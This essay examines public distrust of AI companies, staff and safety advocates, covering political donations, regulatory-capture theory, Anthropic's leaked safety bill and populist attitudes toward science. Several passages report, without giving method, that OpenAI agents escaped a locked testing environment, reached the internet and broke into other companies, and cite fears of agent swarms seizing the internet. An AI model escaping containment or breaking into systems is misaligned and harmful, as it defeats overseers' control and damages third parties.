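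Jasmine Sun's 2026 interviews give more direct evidence about lab staff, and they suggest that the gap over jobs has narrowed. In Pew's survey, 39 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, against 64 percent of the public. Sun told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that she had asked researchers at the leading companies how an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades should prepare for the future. Almost all of them had no idea and thought there wouldn't be many jobs left. The conversations were off the record, and some were with friends, so they can't be turned into a percentage. If they are at all typical, many staff now share the public's fear and keep building anyway, which is a more serious criticism than being unaware of that fear.

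Sun did find ignorance about what people want. Many researchers she knows in San Francisco are excited by a universal basic income and endless leisure, but she says the idea is very unpopular with the public because most Americans want to work. A few influential people she met didn't mind whether humans stayed in charge, and one worried that humans, whom they called "the monkeys", might still be running things. Sun does not think this view is common in the companies.

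Safety advocates and the public are both more worried about AI than most of Pew's experts were, though most people worry first about jobs and false information, not about losing control of a superintelligence. A critic who groups advocates with developers as one remote elite overlooks that advocates' level of concern is closer to the public's.

### Do they vote with their wallets?

Political donations are one way to test the charge that AI staff and safety advocates present self-interest as virtue, since some donors support rules that could cost them money. The donations are also public, because American campaigns and political committees must report the names of people who give them more than $200.

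Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI rules, and to a pro-Trump committee. Leading the Future spent $6 million against Alex Bores through an affiliate. But sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, and three others gave $405,000 to outside groups that supported him. OpenAI staff also gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco whose state AI bill their bosses had publicly opposed.

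Donations from Anthropic employees were larger but are weaker evidence of independence, because the staff agree with their chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave $1 million to Public First, a committee that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, and five employees together gave it $2.2 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself had given $20 million to the nonprofit behind the committee. Anthropic's investors may gain if the rules hurt its rivals more than Anthropic, whereas OpenAI employees who defied their president had no such incentive.

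Most of the gifts cost the donors little. According to Transformer, the median Anthropic donor had given campaigns $6,500 by the end of March 2026, less than 1 percent of an $800,000 pay package. Most staff don't appear in the records, and a few people gave most of the money. Individuals at Anthropic have made $5.29 million in AI-related political donations, according to Transformer's election tracker, and about three quarters of it came in twelve contributions to two groups. A few rich employees with strong opinions have more influence than the rest of the staff combined, and the same is true of rich donors everywhere.

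AI company leaders do not all have the same politics. Sam Altman gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator with a bill to make AI development safer. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave $250,000 to a committee that works to elect Republican senators. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, notes that Brown's earlier donations had not gone to Republicans and that the change came as Anthropic was trying to win over the Trump administration. The change looks like ordinary corporate lobbying, and the culture-war picture of a left-liberal elite doesn't explain it.

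Citation Needed, which tracks political money from 18 AI-related companies, counts $199 million this election cycle. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz accounts for 47 percent, OpenAI for 25 percent and Anthropic for 10 percent. OpenAI's share is about $50 million, roughly what Brockman and his wife gave. Looking only at the industry's total would suggest that AI people oppose safety rules and would miss the dissent among technical staff.

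The evidence from Amodei's company is mixed. In September he called for the industry to slow down, and in October Anthropic filed the documents for its share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and described using AI to improve AI as the core of the business plan. Mowshowitz, the blogger who earlier defended the limited aims of the July staff letter, is not a hostile reader. Share filings normally list every possible risk because investors can sue over omissions, so a company whose chief executive fears catastrophe might have been expected to give it more space.

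### The charges, group by group

The charge of moral condescension has the least evidence behind it. Sun describes plenty of contempt in Silicon Valley, but it is usually aimed at safety advocates, or "doomers", whom people there see as pessimists who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. About half the public told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, so people who despise doomers for their caution also look down on a large part of the country.

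The claim that entry is closed fits AI staff, who need rare technical skills, and effective altruist organizations, which recruit heavily from well-known universities. It fits leaders less well, since Altman and Zuckerberg left university without degrees.

| Charge | Company leaders | Company staff | Safety advocates | Liberal professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ordinary life | Strong, because of wealth | Strong on pay and location, weaker on fears about jobs | Strong on schooling for effective altruists, weak for others | Strong at the top, weak for teachers and nurses |
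| Self-interest presented as virtue | Strong where publicity and lobbying conflict | Mixed: pay depends on growth, but some donors back rules on their employers | Mixed: donors own AI shares that a slowdown would hurt | Mixed: reforms create jobs for reformers and also help others |
| Authority without accountability | Strong | Weak for individuals, some leverage together | Influence without the power to compel | Strong in self-governing professions |
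| Moral condescension | Occasional | Some contempt for "doomers" | Little evidence | Central to the critique, hard to measure |
| Entry closed by credentials | Weak, since capital is the barrier | Strong | Partly, through universities and friendships | Strong in elite institutions, weak for graduates in general |

No group matches all five charges. The charge about authority fits company leaders better than it fits most professionals, and the effective altruists among the safety advocates look most like the educated liberals Hawley attacked in 2019. AI staff are rich, but otherwise they are closest to the engineers the Ehrenreichs described, salaried people whose work serves an owner and who sometimes resent it.

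### Owners and a handful of firms

The leaders of AI companies get their power from owning or controlling firms, whereas a doctor's authority comes from training that other doctors certify, and a licensing board can take it away. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, the first step towards selling its shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will keep control indefinitely through a special class of share. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, also has a role in governing the company, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, and it takes over only once enough founders have left. People who buy the new shares will own part of the company but won't be able to direct it.

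The public has more reason to distrust AI leaders than to distrust doctors, because AI leaders profit directly from the decisions they ask everyone to accept and have no licence to lose. It has less reason to resent credentials, since Anthropic's founders would still decide when to release a model even if the company hired only people without degrees.

There are also very few of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic raised more than $130 billion from about 300 investors and OpenAI more than $180 billion from about 230. That averages over $400 million per investor at Anthropic and nearly $800 million at OpenAI, though many of these investors are probably funds that manage other people's money. Distrust makes more sense when mistakes spread widely, and a flaw in a leading model reaches everyone who uses it, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients.

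The concentration of AI development in a few companies also makes the remedy cheaper. The United States cannot post an inspector beside every doctor, but it could post a team inside each of the half-dozen companies that build the most powerful models.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model without the company's permission, whereas a patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask another doctor, who has the same training and can order the same scan. The public learned about AI in 2026 largely from the companies' own announcements, as the timeline in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) illustrates. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent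 of its internal code. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies.

The hacked companies might have found out about the July breach on their own. For most of the rest, outsiders had to rely on what the company said. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in July over its contract with the Pentagon, told Mission Local that no federal law makes companies report such incidents to the government. "Congress should know about it," he said.

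People have good reason not to trust claims they can't check, whether frightening or reassuring. Sacks's supporters can fairly ask how anyone knows that Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says. But Sacks can't verify that the danger is a hoax either, so his confidence is open to the same doubt. This kind of distrust should lead people to demand access, because voters who reject both the company's word and any inspection have no way to find out who is right.

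### Staff who disagree with their employers

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" looks at first like a protest by staff against owners. It had 1,134 signatories on July 28, 2026, the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Some came from smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. By the next day there were more than 1,200.

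But Amodei, a chief executive, signed the letter too, and OpenAI, a rival company, welcomed it. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and offered to help the government and other laboratories develop the tools for doing so. The letter is therefore poor evidence of a conflict between workers and owners. Signing it also did not commit any company to anything.

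An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", is better evidence. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed it during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that they urged the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says their employers were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The staff were asking their companies to act against a commercial interest. Together with the OpenAI donations to Bores, this shows that at least some staff and owners want different things.

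Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees have power because their talent is hard to replace. Staff can embarrass a company, give money to oppose it or leave, as Turner and Coxon did, but they cannot vote out its leaders. Those who leave also lose the ability to see what happens inside.

Internal dissent makes it less reasonable to distrust everyone in the industry equally. When well-paid employees contradict their employers, the public gets information that a united profession would have kept private. Critics of the professions have long complained that doctors rarely give evidence against other doctors. AI compares well here, at least while employees can speak without ruining themselves, and a law protecting whistleblowers would make their evidence more valuable.

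### Asking for limits instead of deference

Frank's professionals want the public to follow their advice, while a safety advocate who campaigns for testing laws mostly wants companies to submit to someone else's judgement. Both need the public's trust, but the consequences of misplaced trust differ. When parents wrongly trust a school official, their own children suffer, whereas when voters wrongly trust an advocate of testing, the direct cost falls on a few very rich companies and the public loses whatever the delayed models would have given them.

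Opponents of regulation think that second downside is large, and they may be right. Even so, it is strange to accuse campaigners of wanting to rule over ordinary people when the people they want to restrict are Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk.

The difference is only partial. Evaluators such as METR ask for deference, since few people can judge the quality of their tests. A testing law would also give officials and technical experts power to delay products that millions of people want. Some advocates want a ban on superintelligence, which would restrict everyone, including any small company or university that wanted to build it. Distrust is least reasonable towards advocates who ask only for disclosure and inspection, and more reasonable towards those who want the final say over what others may build.

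### Are AI experts harder to hold to account than doctors?

A critic can accept all of this and still say that AI experts are the least accountable professionals, because the technology is so hard to understand that legislators, judges and voters depend on the people they are supposed to supervise. A school board can read a textbook before it overrules a teacher, but a senator who wants to question a claim about an unreleased model has to ask a current, former or aspiring employee of the company.

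This is a serious objection, but much of it would apply to aircraft and medicines as well. Few passengers could check the software that flies their plane. They rely on accident investigators, mandatory reports, liability in court and inspectors who do not work for the airline, which provide accountability without requiring the public to become engineers. Sun gave Qureshi another example from the twentieth century, when unions bargained over the automation of factories. Workers did not have to design the machines to win safer jobs and a share of the gains in wages, but they did need a way to negotiate. Most office workers now facing AI have no union to bargain for them.

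There are also more independent experts than the objection assumes. Most of the university experts Pew surveyed lacked confidence in the companies, and they had the training to say why. They lack access to the models and salaries close to what a laboratory would pay them. A legislature can order companies to provide access and can fund higher salaries. The experts' dependence on the companies is therefore largely a result of decisions that governments have made or failed to make.

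Part of the objection still holds, because an inspector can find out what a company knows, but no law can make the company know more. Evan Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so an inspector would not find one in its files. Doctors can learn from the records of millions of earlier patients, but nobody has such records for machines smarter than their makers. The usual answer is to make developers show that a product is safe before selling it, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would. But a rule that applies only when a product reaches the market would have come too late for the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July, because they escaped from a testing environment.

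## Whether safety rules serve the companies that ask for them

A voter can want inspectors inside AI companies and still oppose a particular law because the companies seem to have written it. This suspicion turns dislike of an elite into opposition to the rules it asks for. Vance and Sacks have both expressed it about AI safety laws, and economists developed the theory behind it decades ago.

### Two economists on who wants regulation

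In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because governments can do things that companies cannot, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states and had not allowed a new airline on the main long-distance routes since its creation in 1938. Each existing airline gained a great deal from this, while each passenger lost only a little on every ticket and so had almost no reason to follow the board's hearings. Stigler thought small groups with a lot at stake usually defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake.

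Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why rules of this kind often have sincere supporters as well. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from selling alcohol illegally while their legal competitors were closed. The two groups never needed to meet, and a politician could please the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' moral arguments.

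Yandle's theory fits the AI dispute better than Trump's hoax claim does, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Safety advocates can be the Baptists, as frightened as they say they are, while the companies profit. But the comparison fits badly in one respect. Sunday bans placed no burden on bootleggers, who were already breaking the law, whereas a testing law would bind Anthropic and OpenAI before anyone else. An AI company would benefit only if the law hurt its competitors more.

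### The argument and a worked example

Fortune (2026) summarizes Sacks's version. Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which eliminates competition from startups and from open-source models. The argument has three premises:

1. Safety rules impose fixed costs, which weigh more on small firms than on large ones.
2. The leading companies ask for these rules.
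3. Those companies profit from them.

A safety report is roughly a fixed cost, meaning one that does not grow with a company's sales. It takes about as many engineers and lawyers whether the model earns millions or billions, so the cost is a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

Suppose a large AI developer has $10 billion in annual revenue, and ten small competitors each have $20 million, of which $4 million is profit. A new law requires tests and reports that cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of the large company's revenue, but it turns each small company's $4 million profit into a $6 million loss, and all ten close. If the large company picks up all their customers and keeps half of the $200 million in new sales as profit, it is $90 million a year better off after paying for its own tests and reports. It therefore has a financial reason to lobby for the law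 even if it believes AI is perfectly safe.

If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the ten small companies pay nothing, stay open and keep their customers, and the large company is $10 million worse off.

The exemption might instead cover developers that used less than a set amount of computing power to train their models. If two of the ten small companies are over that limit, they close, and the large company gains $20 million in profit from their customers, which leaves it $10 million ahead. If complying cost only $1 million a year, all ten small companies would survive without any exemption.

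So the first premise can be true while the third is false, depending on a clause that few voters will read. Even if all three are true, the rules aren't necessarily bad. Drug trials are expensive and favour large pharmaceutical companies, but patients are better off when someone has tested the drug.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, replying to a post by Jack Clark, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

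Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He agreed with Vance that AI should help people and defended Anthropic's support for California's Senate Bill 53, which requires more transparency from AI companies and protects whistleblowers. He presented this support as a practical step while Congress did nothing, and pointed out that the bill's drafters had aimed it only at companies making more than $500 million a year, according to The Decoder.

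The reply is a good one for SB 53. With that exemption, the law looks like the second version of the invented example, in which the large company only loses. The other large companies didn't behave like bootleggers either. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and OpenAI reportedly tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats. If the law had protected incumbents, OpenAI would have had as much to gain from it as Anthropic did. But Sacks was complaining about state laws in general, and a startup that sells across the country may have to follow several, not all of which have California's exemption.

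Timing also counts against the third premise. Amodei was already advocating AI regulation before a Senate committee in July 2023, when Anthropic was about two years old and far smaller than Google or OpenAI. A small company would normally fear the fixed costs of regulation. Anthropic is now among the leaders and stands to gain from those costs. Its support for regulation came before that advantage, though the advantage may have influenced it since.

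### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Besides the outside evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast AI advances. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

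The second step resembles a cartel. Competitors who agree to hold back are always tempted to cheat, so they benefit from a government that punishes cheating. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The legal difficulty is presumably antitrust law, which restricts such agreements. Cartels hold back supply to raise prices, whereas Amodei's plan would let companies sell their existing models as much as they liked. It would still spare them some of the expense of racing one another.

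Sacks answered that the companies were free to slow down and should stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks product liability should keep AI in check, rather than a system of government approval. He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A voluntary slowdown can't hurt startups, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

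Liability is a reasonable remedy for a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, because the victim can sue and the company can pay. It works much less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. It is also harder on small firms, since a big damages award that Google could pay would bankrupt a startup.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Karpf thinks regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable, so he treats Amodei's interests as a reason to give Amodei less power over the rules, rather than a reason to have no rules.

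### The November outline and Sacks's answer

On November 30, 2026, Amodei followed his essay with an outline for legislation. OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by then, eleven weeks after the first essay, no new law had passed.

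*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the five parts of the outline. Companies would assess the risks of every new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release or internal training. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A much more capable new model could not help build the next one until after a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The law would also moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

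Sacks again called this regulatory capture. He wrote that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses increasingly use. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

His description suits some parts of the outline better than others. Risk assessments, tests and resident evaluators are mostly fixed costs, so their effect depends on the exemption, as in the invented example. The waiting period hurts the leading company most, because it would have to do without the help of its own model, the best one, for two or three months while weaker competitors caught up. A limit on the whole industry's rate of progress would help the leading company, because if everybody has to move at the same speed, whoever is ahead when the limit begins tends to stay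 ahead.

Amodei also wants to keep chips from China, block its remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. He offers these measures in response to the fear that safety rules would let China catch up. They would also hold back foreign competitors that could undercut Anthropic's prices, so they fit Stigler's theory more closely than the safety tests do. Sacks would find it hard to object to them, because he built Trump's AI policy around the Chinese threat.

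In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue for safety and that other companies follow its example. He admits a tension, since the example works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but being in the lead accelerates the whole field. An executive who cared only about money would also say that his company had to lead, so actions that cost the company money are better evidence of his motives than this argument.

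Anthropic has taken some steps that slow its own work without binding anyone else. It now waits 14 days after training each model before using it for research that improves later models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. The financial effect may be modest, since EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that the investment firm Wedbush expected the November essay to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or costs.

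### The leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators could take payment from the company they were checking, as long as the amount didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

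Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July with support from both parties. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains that the FRONTIER Act would license independent organizations to judge whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors under such a system to compete at offering "the least bothersome audits". Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings turned out far too generous.

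Hashim's other main complaint is about how the government could block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no weight to the department's expertise. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model as a catastrophic risk. The department could never set standards for what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the law later.

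Sacks also attacked the draft as too broad. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which he wrote would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, that threshold is about one-hundredth of the computing used to train the leading models. Developers seldom publish those figures, so the gap is an estimate, but a fixed threshold does cover more companies each year as chips get cheaper.

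Both complaints could be right. Stigler would predict a law that is easy on the company that drafted it and expensive for smaller ones. The draft is the best evidence in the dispute that Anthropic's interests affect the rules it asks for.

A more charitable explanation for the weak blocking power is that Anthropic had reason to fear officials who could stop its products at will, because the administration had fought it over military contracts. Hashim sees the draft as business interests winning out over safety, but he also thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". He credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

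Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language. He said Anthropic had shown it to a few congressional offices and that it left out provisions the company eventually wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that a company that opens with a weak text will accept weak terms in the final law.

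In Yandle's story, the Baptists and the bootleggers want the same law. In this case the safety advocates, who correspond to the Baptists, read the companies' draft bill and publicly rejected it. Hashim called the bill indefensible, although his employer, Transformer, depends on donors who hold Anthropic shares. Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay asking for licensed testers and a government power to block models. The draft had lacked or severely limited both. The advocates' anger may have influenced him, but an essay commits a company to less than the text of a bill does.

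### Capture by preventing rules

Stigler's reasoning also explains why an industry might end up with no rules. A strict testing law would cost a handful of companies a lot of money, while everyone else would get a slightly lower chance of disaster, and nobody can point to a disaster that a test prevented. The companies therefore have far more reason to hire lobbyists than the public does. Effective altruist donors partly offset this imbalance by funding an organized safety lobby, which is one reason their money attracts so much attention.

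Some of the industry's efforts in 2026 are regulatory capture as clearly as anything Anthropic has done. Trump weakened the plan to review powerful models after Sacks and industry leaders objected, and industry groups spent heavily against candidates who favour testing laws. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have restricted liability, although Sacks prefers liability to regulation as a remedy.

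A company can also support regulation while concentrating on the part that protects it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for governing frontier AI described preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, far more fully than the tests, the thresholds or the organizations that would do the assessments. Policymakers would have to develop most of those later. If Congress passed such a plan as written, the state laws would stop applying at once, and their replacement might take years.

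A weak federal law could be worse than none if it overrides state laws. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override them. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace them with licensed inspectors. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said of Anthropic's draft that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

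Voluntary promises can have a similar effect. On September 29 the leading laboratories signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Amodei welcomed it because it recommended steps much like his own. But no official can punish a company for ignoring the accord, and opponents of a law can cite it as a reason not to pass one. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

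### Telling capture from safety

A law that protects incumbents by keeping competitors out would impose large fixed costs, exempt nobody and have the support of most big companies. A law that protects them by being weak would override stricter laws, let companies choose their inspectors and make the government prove its case in court before acting. The proposals differ considerably on these points.

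| Proposal | Who pushed for it | Who is exempt | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anthropic, among others; OpenAI reportedly resisted | Companies making under $500 million a year, from most duties | The state |
| FRONTIER Act | A Republican and a Democrat in the House | All but very large developers | Licensed independent verifiers |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Anthropic | Developers of models under 10²⁵ operations | Self-certified evaluators, and a federal court |
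| Amodei's November outline | Anthropic | Developers below the frontier | Government or licensed testers, with power to block |
| White House accord | The administration and the leading laboratories | Companies that did not sign | The companies themselves |
| Product liability | Sacks | Nobody | Courts, after the harm |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act show few signs of either kind of capture, apart from the FRONTIER Act's preemption. The accord shows the clearest signs of weakness. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, describes another bipartisan discussion draft that would also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and would require them to be audited by federally licensed organizations. Lawmakers therefore already know how to write rules that exempt startups.

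Sacks has conceded much of this. He wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies." A higher compute limit or a revenue test would meet that objection. But in 2025 he attacked Anthropic's support for state rules even though SB 53 already had a revenue test, so the cost to startups can't be his only objection. He also thinks the danger is exaggerated.

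Cimino has promised to rewrite the preemption wording and suggested that later proposals will address some of the other complaints. If the next version still lets evaluators certify themselves, Anthropic's Amodei will find it hard to explain why his bill would require so much less than he called for in his essay.

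## What distrust of experts did to climate and public health policy

Some people oppose a law because they suspect that the companies it regulates wrote it, and others may oppose it because they distrust the experts who recommended it. Researchers have studied this second motive mostly in climate policy and public health. People who distrust experts tend to oppose the rules experts recommend, but the link is often modest and hard to separate from the burden a rule puts on ordinary people and what their party's leaders say about it.

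### Science-related populism

*Science-related populism* (Mede and Schäfer, 2020) adapts Mudde's definition of populism to science. Science-related populists believe that an immoral academic elite has taken two powers from virtuous ordinary people. The first is the power to decide what scientists study, who does the work and who pays for it. Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro made this kind of claim when he said, shortly before cuts to public universities, that research must "generate immediate return to the taxpayer". The second is the power to decide what counts as true. Populists say that decision should rest on common sense and everyday experience, which they trust more than theories and experiments.

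Plenty of criticism of science falls outside this definition, such as worries about the ethics of biotechnology. Some hostile critics accept the scientific method. Mede and Schäfer cite a study of two right-wing Finnish websites, whose writers thought that research could find the truth but that corrupt researchers were suppressing it. A critic of METR could likewise trust safety tests but want someone else to run them.

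The two demands have different implications for AI rules. People who want a public say over research might well support strict limits on AI developers, since Coxon makes much the same demand when complaining about decisions made on a private company's Slack. But people who trust common sense over experts have little reason to believe an evaluator who reports that a model is dangerous. Someone who holds both views could want AI companies regulated and still reject the evidence a regulator would rely on.

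### How common it is

Researchers measure these attitudes with eight statements, two for each of the definition's four parts: that ordinary people are good, that scientists are bad, and that the people have a right to each of the two powers. One statement is that scientists are "only after their own advantage". People rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and the ratings are averaged for each part. A person's score is the lowest of the four averages, because a science-related populist must hold all four beliefs. Someone who averages 5, 4, 4 and 1 scores 1, although the simple average is 3.5.

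Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Who supports science-related populism?*, put these statements to 1,050 people in Switzerland by telephone in summer 2019. Only 2.8 percent endorsed all four parts, and 55.1 percent rejected at least one. The average score was 2.22, compared with 2.98 for political populism in a German survey that used the same scoring method. People with a university degree, more personal contact with science or more scientific knowledge scored lower. People on the left scored slightly lower than people in the centre, but the right and the centre did not differ significantly. Science-related populists were more interested in science than other people.

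The 2.8 percent figure is probably a little low. Only 2.6 percent of calls produced an interview, and people who resent academics may be quicker to hang up on a survey about science. Nearly half the sample had a university degree, and the researchers did not weight their results by education. Milder versions of the attitude are much more common. Average agreement that common sense should outrank scientific knowledge was 3.16, just above the middle of the scale.

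Trust in scientists is high in most of the world. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 out of 5, and no country had low trust. Seventy-eight percent thought scientists were qualified, but only 57 percent thought most were honest and 42 percent thought they paid attention to other people's views. These answers are closer to the complaint that experts have authority without accountability than to a rejection of expertise. Even so, only 21 percent disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy.

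Cologna and colleagues also found that people with stronger science-related populism trusted scientists less, but the link was tiny. Trust was 0.022 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in populism. Yang and Ma (2026), in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed the data because the trust questions did not work the same way in every country. After they adjusted for this, the link was close to zero and no longer statistically significant.

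Neither result settles much. Yang and Ma could adjust only the ratings of scientists' competence and openness, but populists mainly accuse scientists of dishonesty and bad intentions. Both analyses also controlled for people's trust in the scientific method and their willingness to rely on scientists' advice. Those attitudes overlap so heavily with science-related populism that controlling for them probably removes much of the link.

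### Climate policy

In a study of Britain, the political scientist Robert Huber found that people with stronger populist attitudes, on both the left and the right, were less likely to believe that humans cause climate change and less likely to support environmental protection. Huber, Greussing and Eberl propose two explanations in *From Populism to Climate Scepticism*. Populists may distrust the political institutions that carry out climate policy, or they may distrust the science behind it.

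*It's a Hoax! The Mediating Factors behind Populist Climate Policy Opposition* tested why people with populist attitudes oppose climate policy, using a randomly drawn sample of Dutch citizens in 2019. The researchers used structural equation models to estimate how much of the link between populist attitudes and this opposition ran through other beliefs. The link ran through two beliefs, that climate science is unreliable and that politicians exploit climate change for political gain. The pattern was the same on the left and the right. The belief that climate policies exist to make somebody money did not explain the link.

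The argument over AI in September 2026 involved similar beliefs. Trump called fear of AI a hoax and listed it with climate change, and Sacks's circle suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election. These are claims that the warnings are unreliable and politically exploited, the two beliefs that mattered in the Netherlands. Sacks's regulatory capture argument is about money, the belief that made no difference there. If Dutch opinion on climate is any guide, the hoax claim could do more than the capture argument to turn populists against safety rules, even though the capture argument has much better evidence behind it. However, one survey can't show which attitude came first, and some people may dislike climate policy and then adopt beliefs that justify the dislike.

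Climate views also differ by party. The University of Oxford's *Link between climate scepticism and support for right-wing populists* (2021) describes a study that combined survey answers with the web browsing histories of more than 9,000 people in six countries, including Britain and the United States. Supporters of right-wing parties were much more likely to be sceptical about climate change and to oppose climate-friendly policies. But people choose a party for many reasons, so this finding doesn't show whether those views come from distrust of experts, dislike of taxes or loyalty to a leader.

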